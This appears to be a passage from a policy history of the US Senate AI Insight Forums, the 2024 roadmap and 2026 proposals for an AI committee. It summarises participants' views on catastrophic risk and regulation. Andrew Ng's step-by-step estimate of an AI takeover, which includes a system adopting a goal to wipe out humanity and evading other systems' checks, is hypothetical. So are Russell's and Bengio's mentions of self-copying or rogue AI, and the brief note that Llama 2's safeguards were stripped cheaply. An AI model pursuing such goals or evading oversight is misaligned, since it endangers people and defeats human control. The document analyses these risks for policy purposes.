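Privacy also did not stop guests from representing their employers. Stuart Russell, who attended the eighth forum, said that the people who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in the question. Russell disagreed with them, and nobody can check his account without a record. If he was right, though, the guests were saying the same things in private that they would have said in public.

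Some details of the private discussions soon became public. At the first forum, Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. He told reporters afterwards, and the show of hands became the best-known result of the series. The question was so broad that agreeing committed companies to nothing specific. The guests disagreed about whether Congress should create a new agency or rely on existing bodies, and a public record would have shown who took which side.

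The claim about committees is better supported. Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee, attended on each of the last three forum days. Maria Cantwell, Dick Durbin and Mark Warner, who chaired the Commerce, Judiciary and Intelligence committees respectively, each attended at least once in November. As chairs, all four could schedule markups. According to Miller, Mike Rounds told reporters after the final session that the committees should now say which parts of the subject they wanted to take on.

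This was a fair description of the forums' purpose, but also an admission that three months of meetings had not settled which committee would write what. The forums also could not advance a bill that lacked support. After the elections session, Klobuchar told the *Washington Examiner* that her bill to ban deceptive AI content about candidates needed more sponsors before her own committee might mark it up. Microsoft had endorsed the bill, and Schumer had said elections were a priority.

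The four senators who hosted the forums introduced their own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, around the time they announced the second forum. It would have created a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in software, and ordered reports on subjects such as AI in finance and the military. The bill was modest given that these four senators had the best access to expert advice, although they introduced it before most of the forums had taken place.

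Hickok and Rotenberg go further than the critics of 2023. They argue that holding the forums behind closed doors contributed to the failure of AI bills in that Congress, because the press and public never came to understand the proposals or why they were needed. This is doubtful, because committees held many public hearings on AI in 2023, including one each by Commerce and Homeland Security in the same week as the first forum. Congress continued to hold public hearings in the following years and still did not pass a frontier-AI statute.

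Their complaint about the missing record is much stronger. The hosts later drew on the forums for the roadmap, which recommended billions of dollars in new funding. Nobody outside the room can trace how the hosts got from the discussion to the recommendations, or tell which guests persuaded them.

### Whether AI needs its own committee

The forums temporarily gave the Senate a dedicated place to discuss AI. When they ended, the subject went back to the many committees that claimed jurisdiction over it, and by the autumn of 2026 several Democrats wanted something more permanent.

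*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported on 29 September that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted a dedicated panel because Congress could not otherwise keep up with the technology. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Thune and Schumer asking for a similar committee, to begin with the new Congress in January 2027. His request came after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned of an industry-wide rush to build AI that can improve itself. According to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Senator Gallego's office, the committee would have members and leaders from both parties, hold hearings and recommend legislation. It could also subpoena people to testify and companies to hand over documents.

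The idea became more significant in November, when Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for the post of majority leader. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had attended several of the forums, wrote to both men on 19 November. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he complained that the Senate was acting too slowly and asked for a plan for AI regulation from the first day of the new Congress. He also suggested a select committee to complement the existing committees, with the power and resources to keep pace with AI.

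Van Hollen had already made AI central to his campaign. At a news conference that day, he said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He wanted to change the chamber's procedures so that powerful companies could not stall bills indefinitely.

He replied to Hickenlooper a few days later that he would bring bipartisan AI bills to the floor, including legislation to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies. He also said he would set up a bipartisan joint committee on AI and strengthen the existing committees' oversight of the industry (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

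A select committee belongs to one chamber, which creates it for a particular subject. A joint committee has members from both chambers, so the House would have to agree to it. Neither kind necessarily has the power to write legislation. In the Senate, the Select Committee on Intelligence can send bills to the floor, but the Special Committee on Aging can only investigate and recommend. Most joint committees are also advisory. The main exception was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 and gave control of nuclear legislation for about three decades.

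Gallego's version would be much better than the forums at gathering information. The forums depended on guests accepting invitations and choosing what to disclose, whereas a committee with subpoenas could demand a company's internal test results. It would also have a permanent staff and, if it held open hearings, a public record. But with a panel that only makes recommendations, a frontier-AI bill would still have to wait, as in 2023, for the chair of another committee to schedule a markup. To change that, the Senate would have to give the new committee authority over AI bills, taking some of it from existing committees.

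Creating a new panel would be difficult, because any chair whose committee handles AI has a reason to be wary of a rival. It would also be slow, since the panel would need time to hire staff and settle its jurisdiction. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish guardrails quickly in the new Congress. A majority leader who wanted a law quickly might do better to promise floor time to a committee that already has a bill. But this would leave the overlap among committees unresolved, and a broad bill would still need several chairs to cooperate.

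Democrats reelected Schumer as leader in a secret ballot on 1 December, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) reported that Van Hollen received 12 votes. The contest was about much more than AI, including calls for a new face after Schumer's decade as leader, so the result does not show whether Democrats favored a joint committee. Schumer, who created the forums, will again decide which AI measures reach the floor. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats, four short of the number needed to end debate on their own.

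## What forum participants said about regulation and catastrophic risk

All 22 guests at the first forum raised their hands for a government role in regulating AI, and Schumer took this as a message that Congress had to try to act. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, the transcript of his remarks to reporters outside the room, he also said voluntary promises would not be enough because rogue companies would ignore them and drag everyone else down to "the lowest common denominator". This is a good argument for binding rules, but it supports a labeling rule for fake images as much as a license for frontier models.

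The Hill reported that participants reached no clear consensus on how to regulate AI or which agency should do it. Elon Musk wanted a federal department of AI, according to ETCentric's *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum* (2023), while others preferred existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. Fortune (2023) noted that the executives' recommendations largely followed their companies' interests. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download, praised open source for leveling the playing field.

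Llama 2 also caused one of the few sharp exchanges of the day. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said his engineers had got the model to explain in detail how to make weaponized anthrax, and he and Zuckerberg argued about it. Both men had raised their hands in support of a government role, but that could mean either stopping Meta from releasing its next model or protecting its right to do so.

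### Seventeen answers to one question

The eighth forum, on 6 December, was the only one devoted to catastrophic risk. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said its purpose was to consider "what guardrails, if any" could prevent long-term harm. He wanted to know whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen, and whether other countries would hold back if the United States did. He also asked the guests to avoid the usual comparisons with electricity, fire and nuclear power, but their written statements made many such comparisons.

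Schumer then asked each guest for their p(doom), or odds of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term is slang among AI researchers and has no agreed definition. One person may mean human extinction within a century and another a permanent loss of control at any date, so their numbers are not comparable. Guests had little time to explain which they meant in 30 seconds.

The answers were "all over the place", a participant told Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), and some guests declined to give one. Schumer would not tell reporters his own number. Only a few of the answers are public:

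- Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to control smarter-than-human AI, gave a figure in the double digits. He told Miller that the exact number mattered little to him. A coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette (50, 25 and about 17 percent) were all unacceptable odds.
- Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.
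- Several guests said zero. Their names are not public.

Omaar's comparison is weaker than it looks. Physicists could answer the black-hole worry by pointing out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying anything, but there is no comparable natural record for AI.

Stuart Russell rejected Schumer's question. He said doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people were deciding what would happen, not predicting it like the weather. He was right that the number depends on what people do. Someone could think the danger high if Congress did nothing and low under strict rules, and the question did not separate the two. But Congress still needs a rough idea of the odds to decide how much cost to impose on an industry. Russell had a better reply to those who answered zero. He said they would be entitled to their confidence if they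 knew how to control such systems, but nobody in the room claimed to know.

If the zeros came almost entirely from people with a financial interest, as Russell said, senators had reason to discount them, though an interested person can still be right. Financial interests also didn't lead everyone to the same view, since the guests from Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote that catastrophe was a serious possibility. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs the investment firm AI Fund, made the opposite accusation in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023). He wrote that large companies stir up fear to win rules that shut out competitors, and that nonprofits do it to raise money. Guests told Miller that participants quickly dismissed the idea that the alarm was a ploy for regulatory capture.

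Some participants found it surreal to discuss p(doom) in the Senate. By September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), p(doom) had become a gut-level question for lawmakers and millions of ordinary people, many of whom had just learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, sometimes far higher.

### Proof of safety before release

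The guests' written statements better show what they wanted from Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 of the 17 guests.

Yoshua Bengio, Bourgon and Russell all wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compared a powerful model to a new drug, which counts as unsafe until its manufacturer shows otherwise. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before full training as well as before deployment, which answered a question the summer hearings had left open. The government would require developers to register models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A regulator would also be able to shut models down, in case a developer was unscrupulous or an owner found a dangerous model too profitable to turn off.

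Bengio did not think regulation would be enough. He wanted governments to fund several nonprofit frontier laboratories in different democracies to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If one laboratory's AI went rogue, the others could help defend against it.

Bourgon (2023) was more pessimistic, writing in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He asked for a new office with the power to license frontier development. In the meantime, companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, the new testing body in the Commerce Department. The institute would be able to halt development if it found a national security emergency.

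Bourgon had noticed a possible gap in Biden's executive order, which required developers to report the results of their safety tests but did not clearly require them to run any. Such a rule gives a company that suspects a problem a reason not to test for it. He also wanted Congress to create a registry of advanced AI chips and fund stricter enforcement of export controls. His long-term goal was a coalition of countries that would refuse to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

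In July, Russell had focused on withdrawing AI systems that misbehaved. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) focused instead on what developers should have to prove before release. At a minimum, they would have to show that a system would not do obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself or revealing classified information. He admitted that "safe" was still too vague to serve as a legal requirement and that a system could pass all these tests and still do harm.

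Developers could not have supplied such proof in 2023. Russell himself wrote that the internal workings of large language models were largely impossible to understand. A strict version of the rule would therefore have stopped frontier development until the science improved. Bourgon would have welcomed this, but it differed greatly from Schumer's framework, which made innovation the "north star".

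### Company policies as a model

The two guests from leading AI laboratories mostly described what their own companies were doing. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023). The policy sets safety levels loosely modeled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models require stricter precautions, and the company has to pause training if its precautions fall behind. Kaplan offered the policy as a prototype for later regulation but did not ask Congress to enact anything.

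*Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) described a similar framework that OpenAI was still writing. Mądry's team would track four dangers: personalized persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act autonomously. He did not ask Congress for anything either.

Kaplan's and Mądry's written statements differed markedly from the testimony at the public hearings, where Altman had asked for a licensing agency and Amodei for mandatory tests before release. Kaplan and Mądry may have repeated those requests aloud, but they left them out of their statements. Bourgon had already explained in his statement why voluntary policies were not enough. The money to be made from more capable models gives companies a powerful reason to keep developing them even when the risks are severe. A company can also rewrite its own policy, so a promise to pause is hard to rely on.

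### Rules for uses, and better estimates

Ng wanted Congress to regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices and lending software, and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared large models to powerful electric motors. Horsepower is a poor guide to whether a motor will drive a blender or a weapon. He therefore thought it was a mistake to judge a model's risk by the computing power used to train it, and preferred to look at what an application does and how many people use it. He also asked for laws that would give researchers, journalists and agencies access to data from the largest platforms.

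This approach works well for a medical device because a regulator can inspect the finished product. With general-purpose models, there may be no separate application to inspect, a weakness Hirono had pointed out in IBM's similar plan. Bengio accepted computing power as a measure, though imperfect, because regulators can know it before training starts.

Ng also asked Congress to fund NIST, the Energy Department and other agencies to estimate the risks properly. To show how, he broke an AI takeover into steps and multiplied their probabilities. He gave less than a 0.1 percent chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, less than 1 percent that other leading systems would fail to catch it, and less than 1 percent that the system would gain the means to kill everyone. The product of these upper limits is one in 10 million over a century.

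Ng called the calculation hypothetical, and its result depends heavily on his guesses. If each of the three figures were ten times higher, the answer would be one in 10,000. The steps are also related, because companies train their models in similar ways, and a flaw that turned one system against people could well affect the systems that were supposed to catch it. Still, with this method people have to say which step they disagree about, which they don't have to do with a bare p(doom).

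A week later, in his letter *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), Ng described giving GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, telling it to reduce carbon emissions and pointing out that humans were the main cause. Despite many attempts, he could not get it to use the function. The result is reassuring about GPT-4, but it does not answer Bourgon and Kaplan, who were not worried about the models of 2023. Ng took deliberate misuse more seriously and thought AI-assisted bioweapons deserved more study. He expected AI to make little difference to bioweapons, because speeding up a step that takes 10 percent of the work leaves the other 90 percent.

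In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it and prepare a plan in case anyone built it. Because companies would take part voluntarily, the institute might not hear about a system that its developer wanted to keep secret.

### Present harms first

Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, argued that Congress should start with the harm AI was already doing (*Written Statement of Janet Haven*, 2023). She pointed to biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing. She did not dismiss catastrophe, but thought no evidence justified making it lawmakers' main concern. She asked for mandatory testing, evaluation and reporting; protection against discrimination; and a way for the public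 to influence how companies design and use AI. She also wanted agencies and companies to be able to reject a system that tests had shown to be unsafe.

Haven argued that the same rules would help uncover new dangers as they emerged. This is partly true, because a law that required testing would create expertise and habits that a frontier regulator could use. But a test for bias in a hiring tool would not reveal whether a model could help design a virus, so Congress would have to require both kinds of test.

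Haven, Bengio, Bourgon and Russell all wanted some form of mandatory testing. A bill limited to testing would probably have had the widest support among the guests who wanted new rules, though they would still have disagreed about which models to test and what should happen to one that failed.

### Open models

Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, mostly wanted Congress to hold back from regulating AI. He is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. He wrote that "doomerism" offered little or no data, that licensing would help large incumbents at the expense of start-ups, and that heavy regulation could give China the lead in AI. Above all, he opposed limits on open-source AI, arguing that public code lets many people find and fix flaws and lets academics study systems they could never afford to build.

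Bengio objected that a model's protections are easy to remove once anyone can download it. Researchers had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 with little effort and a few hundred dollars. A flaw found after release remains in the copies already in circulation. Bengio therefore wanted a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful frontier model could be open. Russell would have required every open copy to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down, but he did not explain how to stop users from deleting that code.

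Casado also wrote, wrongly, that the industry had solved the "blackbox" problem, meaning that people could now explain how AI models reach their conclusions. In a statement for the same forum, Kaplan, whose company was a leader in that research, called the problem very difficult.

Open models had caused less disagreement a month earlier, at the sixth forum. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, which promotes an open internet, had expected others to present them as a threat to national security and was surprised that the discussion was not divisive. He accepted that AI might pose security risks in the future but called the link to open source a "red herring". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the useful question was how to release and use open models responsibly.

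### Who pays for harm

The sixth forum's discussion of liability focused on whether Section 230 protects companies from lawsuits over what their chatbots write. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, argued that it should not, because generative AI creates new content and does not just host what other people say. Daniel Castro of ITIF compared generative AI to a search engine, which also responds to users' requests with information from other sources. ITIF wanted Congress to amend the law so that fear of lawsuits would not discourage innovation. Arnold had the better argument for cases in which a chatbot invents an accusation, since no third party made it.

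Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thought existing copyright and civil rights law could handle many cases, and he wanted an expert digital regulator for the rest. According to Jain, most guests agreed that liability should fall on whichever company was best placed to prevent the harm. This principle is sensible but leaves the hard cases to the courts. For example, if someone else removes the safeguards from an open model and uses it in an attack, a court would have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen this and kept the model closed.

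### Research money and elections

Catastrophic risk was also a minor subject at the second forum, on innovation, even though Max Tegmark and Marc Andreessen attended. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had organized the pause letter, and Andreessen, an investor, had just published a manifesto that appeared to equate AI regulation with murder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told VentureBeat that such issues "came up but didn't dominate". He would have liked more time on specific regulatory frameworks. Evan Smith, who runs the supply-chain company Altana, was pleased to hear firm objections to a federal agency that would license "all things AI".

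The industry guests talked mostly about public money for research. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said this seemed to appeal to Schumer, who thought of the forums as AI's version of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip manufacturing. One guest at the first forum had already suggested $32 billion. Although the CHIPS Act was an encouraging precedent for spending, it was a poor one for regulation, because companies have much less reason to oppose subsidies than rules that restrict them.

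Congress had a deadline for dealing with AI's risks to elections, but no one could give senators a date for the dangers that Bengio and Bourgon described. At the fifth forum, Schumer cited a poll in which nearly six in ten adults feared that AI would spread more false information in the 2024 campaign, and he later named elections as one of his highest priorities for legislation. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law described two activists who had made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, largely to Black Americans, to scare them out of voting by mail. He said that with AI they could have cloned the voice of someone the voters trusted. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that existing laws still apply when a bad actor uses AI. The robocallers had lost in court under the Voting Rights Act. But Congress still had an obvious reason to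 act before November 2024, and Amy Klobuchar already had bills on political ads.

### What Schumer concluded

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) ended the eighth forum with four points he thought everyone could accept. He said that AI could do great good or great harm, and that competition among open-source developers could improve safety if the leading companies became more open. He also said that the government had to create and enforce guardrails against unscrupulous companies, and that it should support alignment research. Bengio and Russell were unlikely to accept the point about open source without major conditions. Schumer had dropped the "if any" he attached to guardrails in his opening remarks, but he still did not say what the guardrails should be.

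He told reporters afterwards that some guests were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* nevertheless reported a clear divide over how serious the danger was. Todd Young thought there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and wanted a way to measure them. Mike Rounds said the hosts had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, because committees would be less willing to work on bills the four senators had already claimed.

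Schumer said the subject was so broad that he did not expect Congress to legislate in every area, but that the hosts could still support good ideas from the committees. After the national security forum that afternoon, he said there was agreement on the need for more investment in defense, including money to research, develop and buy military AI.

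## The May 2024 roadmap and its $32 billion spending target

On 15 May 2024, five months after the last forum, the four senators published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, counted more than 80 recommendations to guide the Senate's committees. The boldest was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense, roughly ten times what it was then spending on such research.

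### The eight parts

The recommendations fill 16 of the roadmap's 31 pages. Their eight parts cover the same subjects as the second to ninth forums. Most of the remaining pages list the forum guests and summarize the discussions.

The roadmap's longest part, on innovation, mainly lists things for Congress to fund. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted money for research at the science agencies, prize competitions, chip design and the AI Safety Institute, and listed defense funding separately. The senators also asked for legislation on worker retraining and suggested making immigration easier for skilled scientists and engineers. The national security part covers topics ranging from security clearances for AI specialists to space debris.

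The roadmap's half-page section on elections recommends no bills, even though Schumer had made elections his top priority and the Rules Committee was marking up three election bills the day the roadmap was released. The senators instead encouraged AI companies to put protections in place before November and to work with committees on watermarks for election content.

The group was more definite about privacy, supporting a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" that would address issues including data brokers and consumers' rights over their data. But Schumer would not endorse the leading privacy bill, according to Axios. On copyright, the senators mostly advised committees to wait for reports from the Copyright Office and the patent office. They also suggested that committees evaluate whether developers should have to disclose their training data.

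### What the verbs asked for

The senators had no power to instruct committees, so nearly every request begins with "encourages", though the requests vary a good deal in strength.

In its strongest recommendations, the group encouraged committees to "develop legislation" on sexual abuse images of children, worker training, standards for AI in critical infrastructure, and research into the risks of AI. In weaker ones, it encouraged them to "consider legislation", for example to protect patients or to ban social scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their behavior. In the weakest, it asked them to consider whether a law was needed on issues such as liability for harm and unauthorized copies of a person's voice or likeness.

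The roadmap's verbs generally weaken as the subject becomes more contentious. Few senators would oppose a law against child abuse images, but a liability law would set trial lawyers and consumer groups against the technology industry. Because the roadmap was a consensus document, its wording is a fair guide to where the four senators' agreement ended.

The roadmap endorsed the CREATE AI Act more clearly than any other bill. The act would set up a national computing resource for researchers. Heinrich, Young and Rounds, three of the four senators who wrote the roadmap, had sponsored it.

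### High-impact uses

High-impact uses of AI are those that can seriously affect someone's life, such as lending, housing, health care and policing. The group started from the position that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws apply to AI, and that Congress should make sure they work. This is a reasonable place to begin, since a lender that discriminates breaks the law with or without software.

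Regulators may be unable to tell why an AI system rejected someone. The senators acknowledged that where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, the opacity of some AI "may be unacceptable". They asked each committee to look for gaps in the laws under its jurisdiction and to draft language to fill them "as needed". The new language should give regulators access to the information they need to enforce existing law. It should also, "if necessary", place requirements such as testing, transparency and explainability on high-risk uses, case by case.

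A committee that followed this advice could write a strong law on tenant screening, for example, or decide that it had found no gap. The group was more definite about a few uses. Besides the laws on child abuse images and critical infrastructure, it encouraged committees to develop one to ensure that financial companies use accurate and representative data in their AI models. It asked them only to investigate the opportunities and risks of AI in housing. It also asked them to review whether any uses besides social scoring should be banned or tightly limited.

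The senators had retreated a long way on explainability. In June 2023 Schumer called it perhaps the most important part of his framework, but the roadmap only encourages committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary". Some caution was justified because researchers still could not fully explain the largest models, though a requirement limited to loan or benefit decisions would not have depended on explaining them, since lenders can use simpler models.

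On discrimination, the senators acknowledged that "some have concerns" about unequal effects on different groups. The group's own summary of the fourth forum records that several guests had described such effects as already happening.

The senators used much firmer language about the government's own purchases, saying that the federal government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" of the AI systems it buys. Congress controls those purchases directly, and a company that dislikes the conditions can decline to sell. A purchasing rule can still influence the wider market if developers don't want to build a separate version for the government.

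### Long-term risk

The part on safeguarding against AI risks is less than two pages long. In it, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group first encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". The industry would write those standards, and no one would enforce them. After the first forum, Schumer himself had told reporters that voluntary promises would not restrain rogue companies.

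The senators then discussed a "risk regime", meaning a way to decide which AI systems should face which rules. Forum guests had proposed several. One would sort models by technical measures, such as the computing power used in training or the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Another, preferred by IBM and Andrew Ng, would sort them by use. The senators favored a third, which would sort them by capabilities, or what a model can do.

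This was probably the best choice in principle, and Sam Altman had preferred it at his first hearing. But the senators recognized that nobody could yet measure many of the relevant capabilities well, so they suggested that committees explore "proxy metrics" until better tests existed. Computing power is the obvious candidate, so a law based on the roadmap might still have used a computing threshold, at least for its first few years.

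The group also said the regime should protect companies' proprietary information, allow innovation to continue, keep up with research on capabilities, and cover short-, medium- and long-term risks. It did not say which capabilities should trigger a rule, or what the rule would require.

In the roadmap's most important sentence for a frontier-AI statute, the senators encouraged committees to develop "an analytical framework that specifies what circumstances would warrant a requirement" for evaluating models before deployment. They did not propose a requirement or ask committees to draft one, so a committee could have fulfilled the request with only a memo.

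The roadmap treats open models similarly, asking committees to investigate the policy implications of different ways to release a model. It proposes no license, new agency or penalties, though Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework with all the main parts of such a regime eight months earlier.

The science of testing AI systems was still young in May 2024, which was a reason to go slowly. In July 2023 Dario Amodei had warned that officials who could not measure a danger would become a rubber stamp, and the roadmap's requests for research and testing methods address that problem directly. But some useful requirements do not depend on mature tests. Congress could have required developers to register large training runs, as Yoshua Bengio proposed, or to report serious incidents, as all three witnesses at the July hearing wanted. President Biden's executive order already required some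 reporting, and the senators could have recommended writing that requirement into law.

The group's summary of the eighth forum may help explain the omission. It says that participants differed widely in how concerned they were but mostly agreed that more research and collaboration were needed. It does not mention that several guests had asked in writing for mandatory testing or a regulator with the power to halt development, so a senator who read only the summary would not know about those proposals.

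The roadmap covers artificial general intelligence in its national security section. The senators noted that experts disagree about what the term means, and asked committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and then develop a policy. This approach is closer to what Hodan Omaar and Ng had wanted at the eighth forum than to the proposals of Bengio or Malo Bourgon, who thought the danger already justified binding rules.

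In the same part, the senators suggested the roadmap's most drastic idea, a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should treat it as classified. Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, compared this to a new version of Restricted Data, the category the Energy Department uses for nuclear weapons information. A company could hardly sell a classified model to the public or release it for download. The senators were therefore willing to consider very strict control of frontier AI when the threat was a foreign government, but they left even this to further study.

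### Why the group chose separate bills

The working group intended committees to turn the roadmap's recommendations into separate bills, each moving forward when it was ready, rather than one large bill. Shortly before the roadmap's release, Schumer told an AI conference that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*).

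Schumer also gave an institutional reason in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. Committees "do the legislating", he said, and their chairs and senior minority members were eager to start. A package from the majority leader's office would have cut across all of those committees. There was also little time for one, since the election was less than six months away and, as Axios noted, the Senate had few remaining opportunities for floor action. House lawmakers preferred individual bills. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Young, too, played down the chances of one overarching AI law.

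All of this was realistic, but the decision not to hold back the easy bills gave up leverage for the hard ones. When a package combines research money with safety rules, senators who want one can be made to accept the other. Separate bills each need their own majority. Spending and deepfake bills can find one more easily than bills that impose duties on frontier developers, because they have more supporters and fewer organized opponents.

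Schumer hoped to pass legislation by the end of the year. He also planned to meet the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who had recently said that the Biden administration was trying to regulate AI too closely.

### Praise from business, anger from civil society

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had attended the first forum, commended the roadmap and promised to help "bring this roadmap to life". *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), a collection of reactions, also includes a statement from Chamber of Progress. The technology industry group welcomed the absence of "AI scaremongering" and of calls for a single federal agency.

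The Chamber of Commerce liked the research money, the review of gaps in existing law and the support for skilled immigration, all of which it had long requested. It worried that the roadmap lacked a coherent international strategy and did not explain how the government would find enough experts. The second concern was a good one, because a regime based on capabilities needs people who can measure them. Blumenthal had raised the same problem a year earlier.

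Some supporters of innovation thought the group had worried too much about AI's risks. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, praised the work on talent and measurement but objected to the passages on export controls and classified models. He thought those passages addressed "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

Civil-society groups were mostly disappointed or angry. Damon Hewitt, who had told the fifth forum about the robocalls of 2020, said the roadmap was more like a treadmill, with much energy and little movement. Janet Haven called it a "warmed-over white paper" of suggestions to consider and explore. Law professor Spencer Overton noted that the word "bias" appeared only three times, two of them in the appendix. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a guest at the second forum, found it telling that the groups celebrating the roadmap had always opposed AI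 regulation.

Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge welcomed the roadmap's support for a privacy law and its attention to deepfakes, but still wanted an expert regulator. Alexandra Reeve Givens thought the real test would be whether the four senators helped pass the parts about guardrails.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made the harshest accusation. They said the forums were a "stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process. This is hard to prove. Committees could mark up bills without permission from the senators who ran the forums, and they held hearings throughout. But many members probably waited to see what the majority leader, who controlled the floor, would produce.

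On 20 May critics published an alternative to the roadmap, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, wrote it with a dozen others, including AI Now and the privacy organization EPIC. EPIC (2024) said that it and 52 other organizations and advocates had released the document. It lists 206 resources on harms from AI and makes eleven demands for enforceable law, covering competition, immigration, poverty and climate change as well as civil rights, labor and privacy. According to Axios (2024), the groups' main complaint was that the roadmap included a commitment to spend taxpayers' money on innovation but no account of how it would help people.

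The groups were right that the roadmap barely covers some of these subjects, such as the market power of the largest AI companies. Some of their claims about the forums are weaker. They wrote that 41 percent of participants in the nine forums had ties to the technology industry, but this matches Miller's count for the first six forums, 44 of 108. They also wrote that the forum on high-impact uses had included no critics of law enforcement technology, but one of its guests, Surya Mattu, had co-written a well-known ProPublica investigation of bias in software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

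None of the eleven demands concerns catastrophic risk, but the groups wanted companies to validate and test their systems, and Kak and West wanted companies to demonstrate that products were safe before release. Bengio and Stuart Russell had asked for much the same thing for different reasons. A Senate bill on testing before release might have united people worried about biased hiring tools with people worried about pandemics, but the roadmap contained no bill text for them to support.

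The senators do not appear to have answered the alternative report, but Schumer had already defended the process on the day the roadmap came out. "We had experts from all walks of life", Michigan Public (2024) quoted him as saying, including people from civil rights and labor groups and critics of AI. In his floor speech he added that innovation included "sustainable innovation", meaning guardrails against harms such as bias and job losses. He also said that compromise was better than getting nothing done. His defense addressed who had taken part, but the critics mainly objected that those participants had made so little difference to the recommendations.

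### Where the $32 billion came from

The spending target came from the March 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, later a guest at two of the forums, chaired the commission. It estimated that federal agencies had spent about $1 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2020, according to Ambrose, and proposed doubling the figure every year for five years, to about $32 billion.

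Under the commission's schedule, spending would double each year from a base of $1 billion, reaching $2 billion in fiscal 2022 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026, and then stay at that level. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that this would bring federal AI spending close to federal spending on biomedical research. Part of the money would go through a new National Technology Foundation. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* described it as a sister organization to the National Science Foundation (NSF) that would take bigger risks and move ideas from the laboratory to the market.

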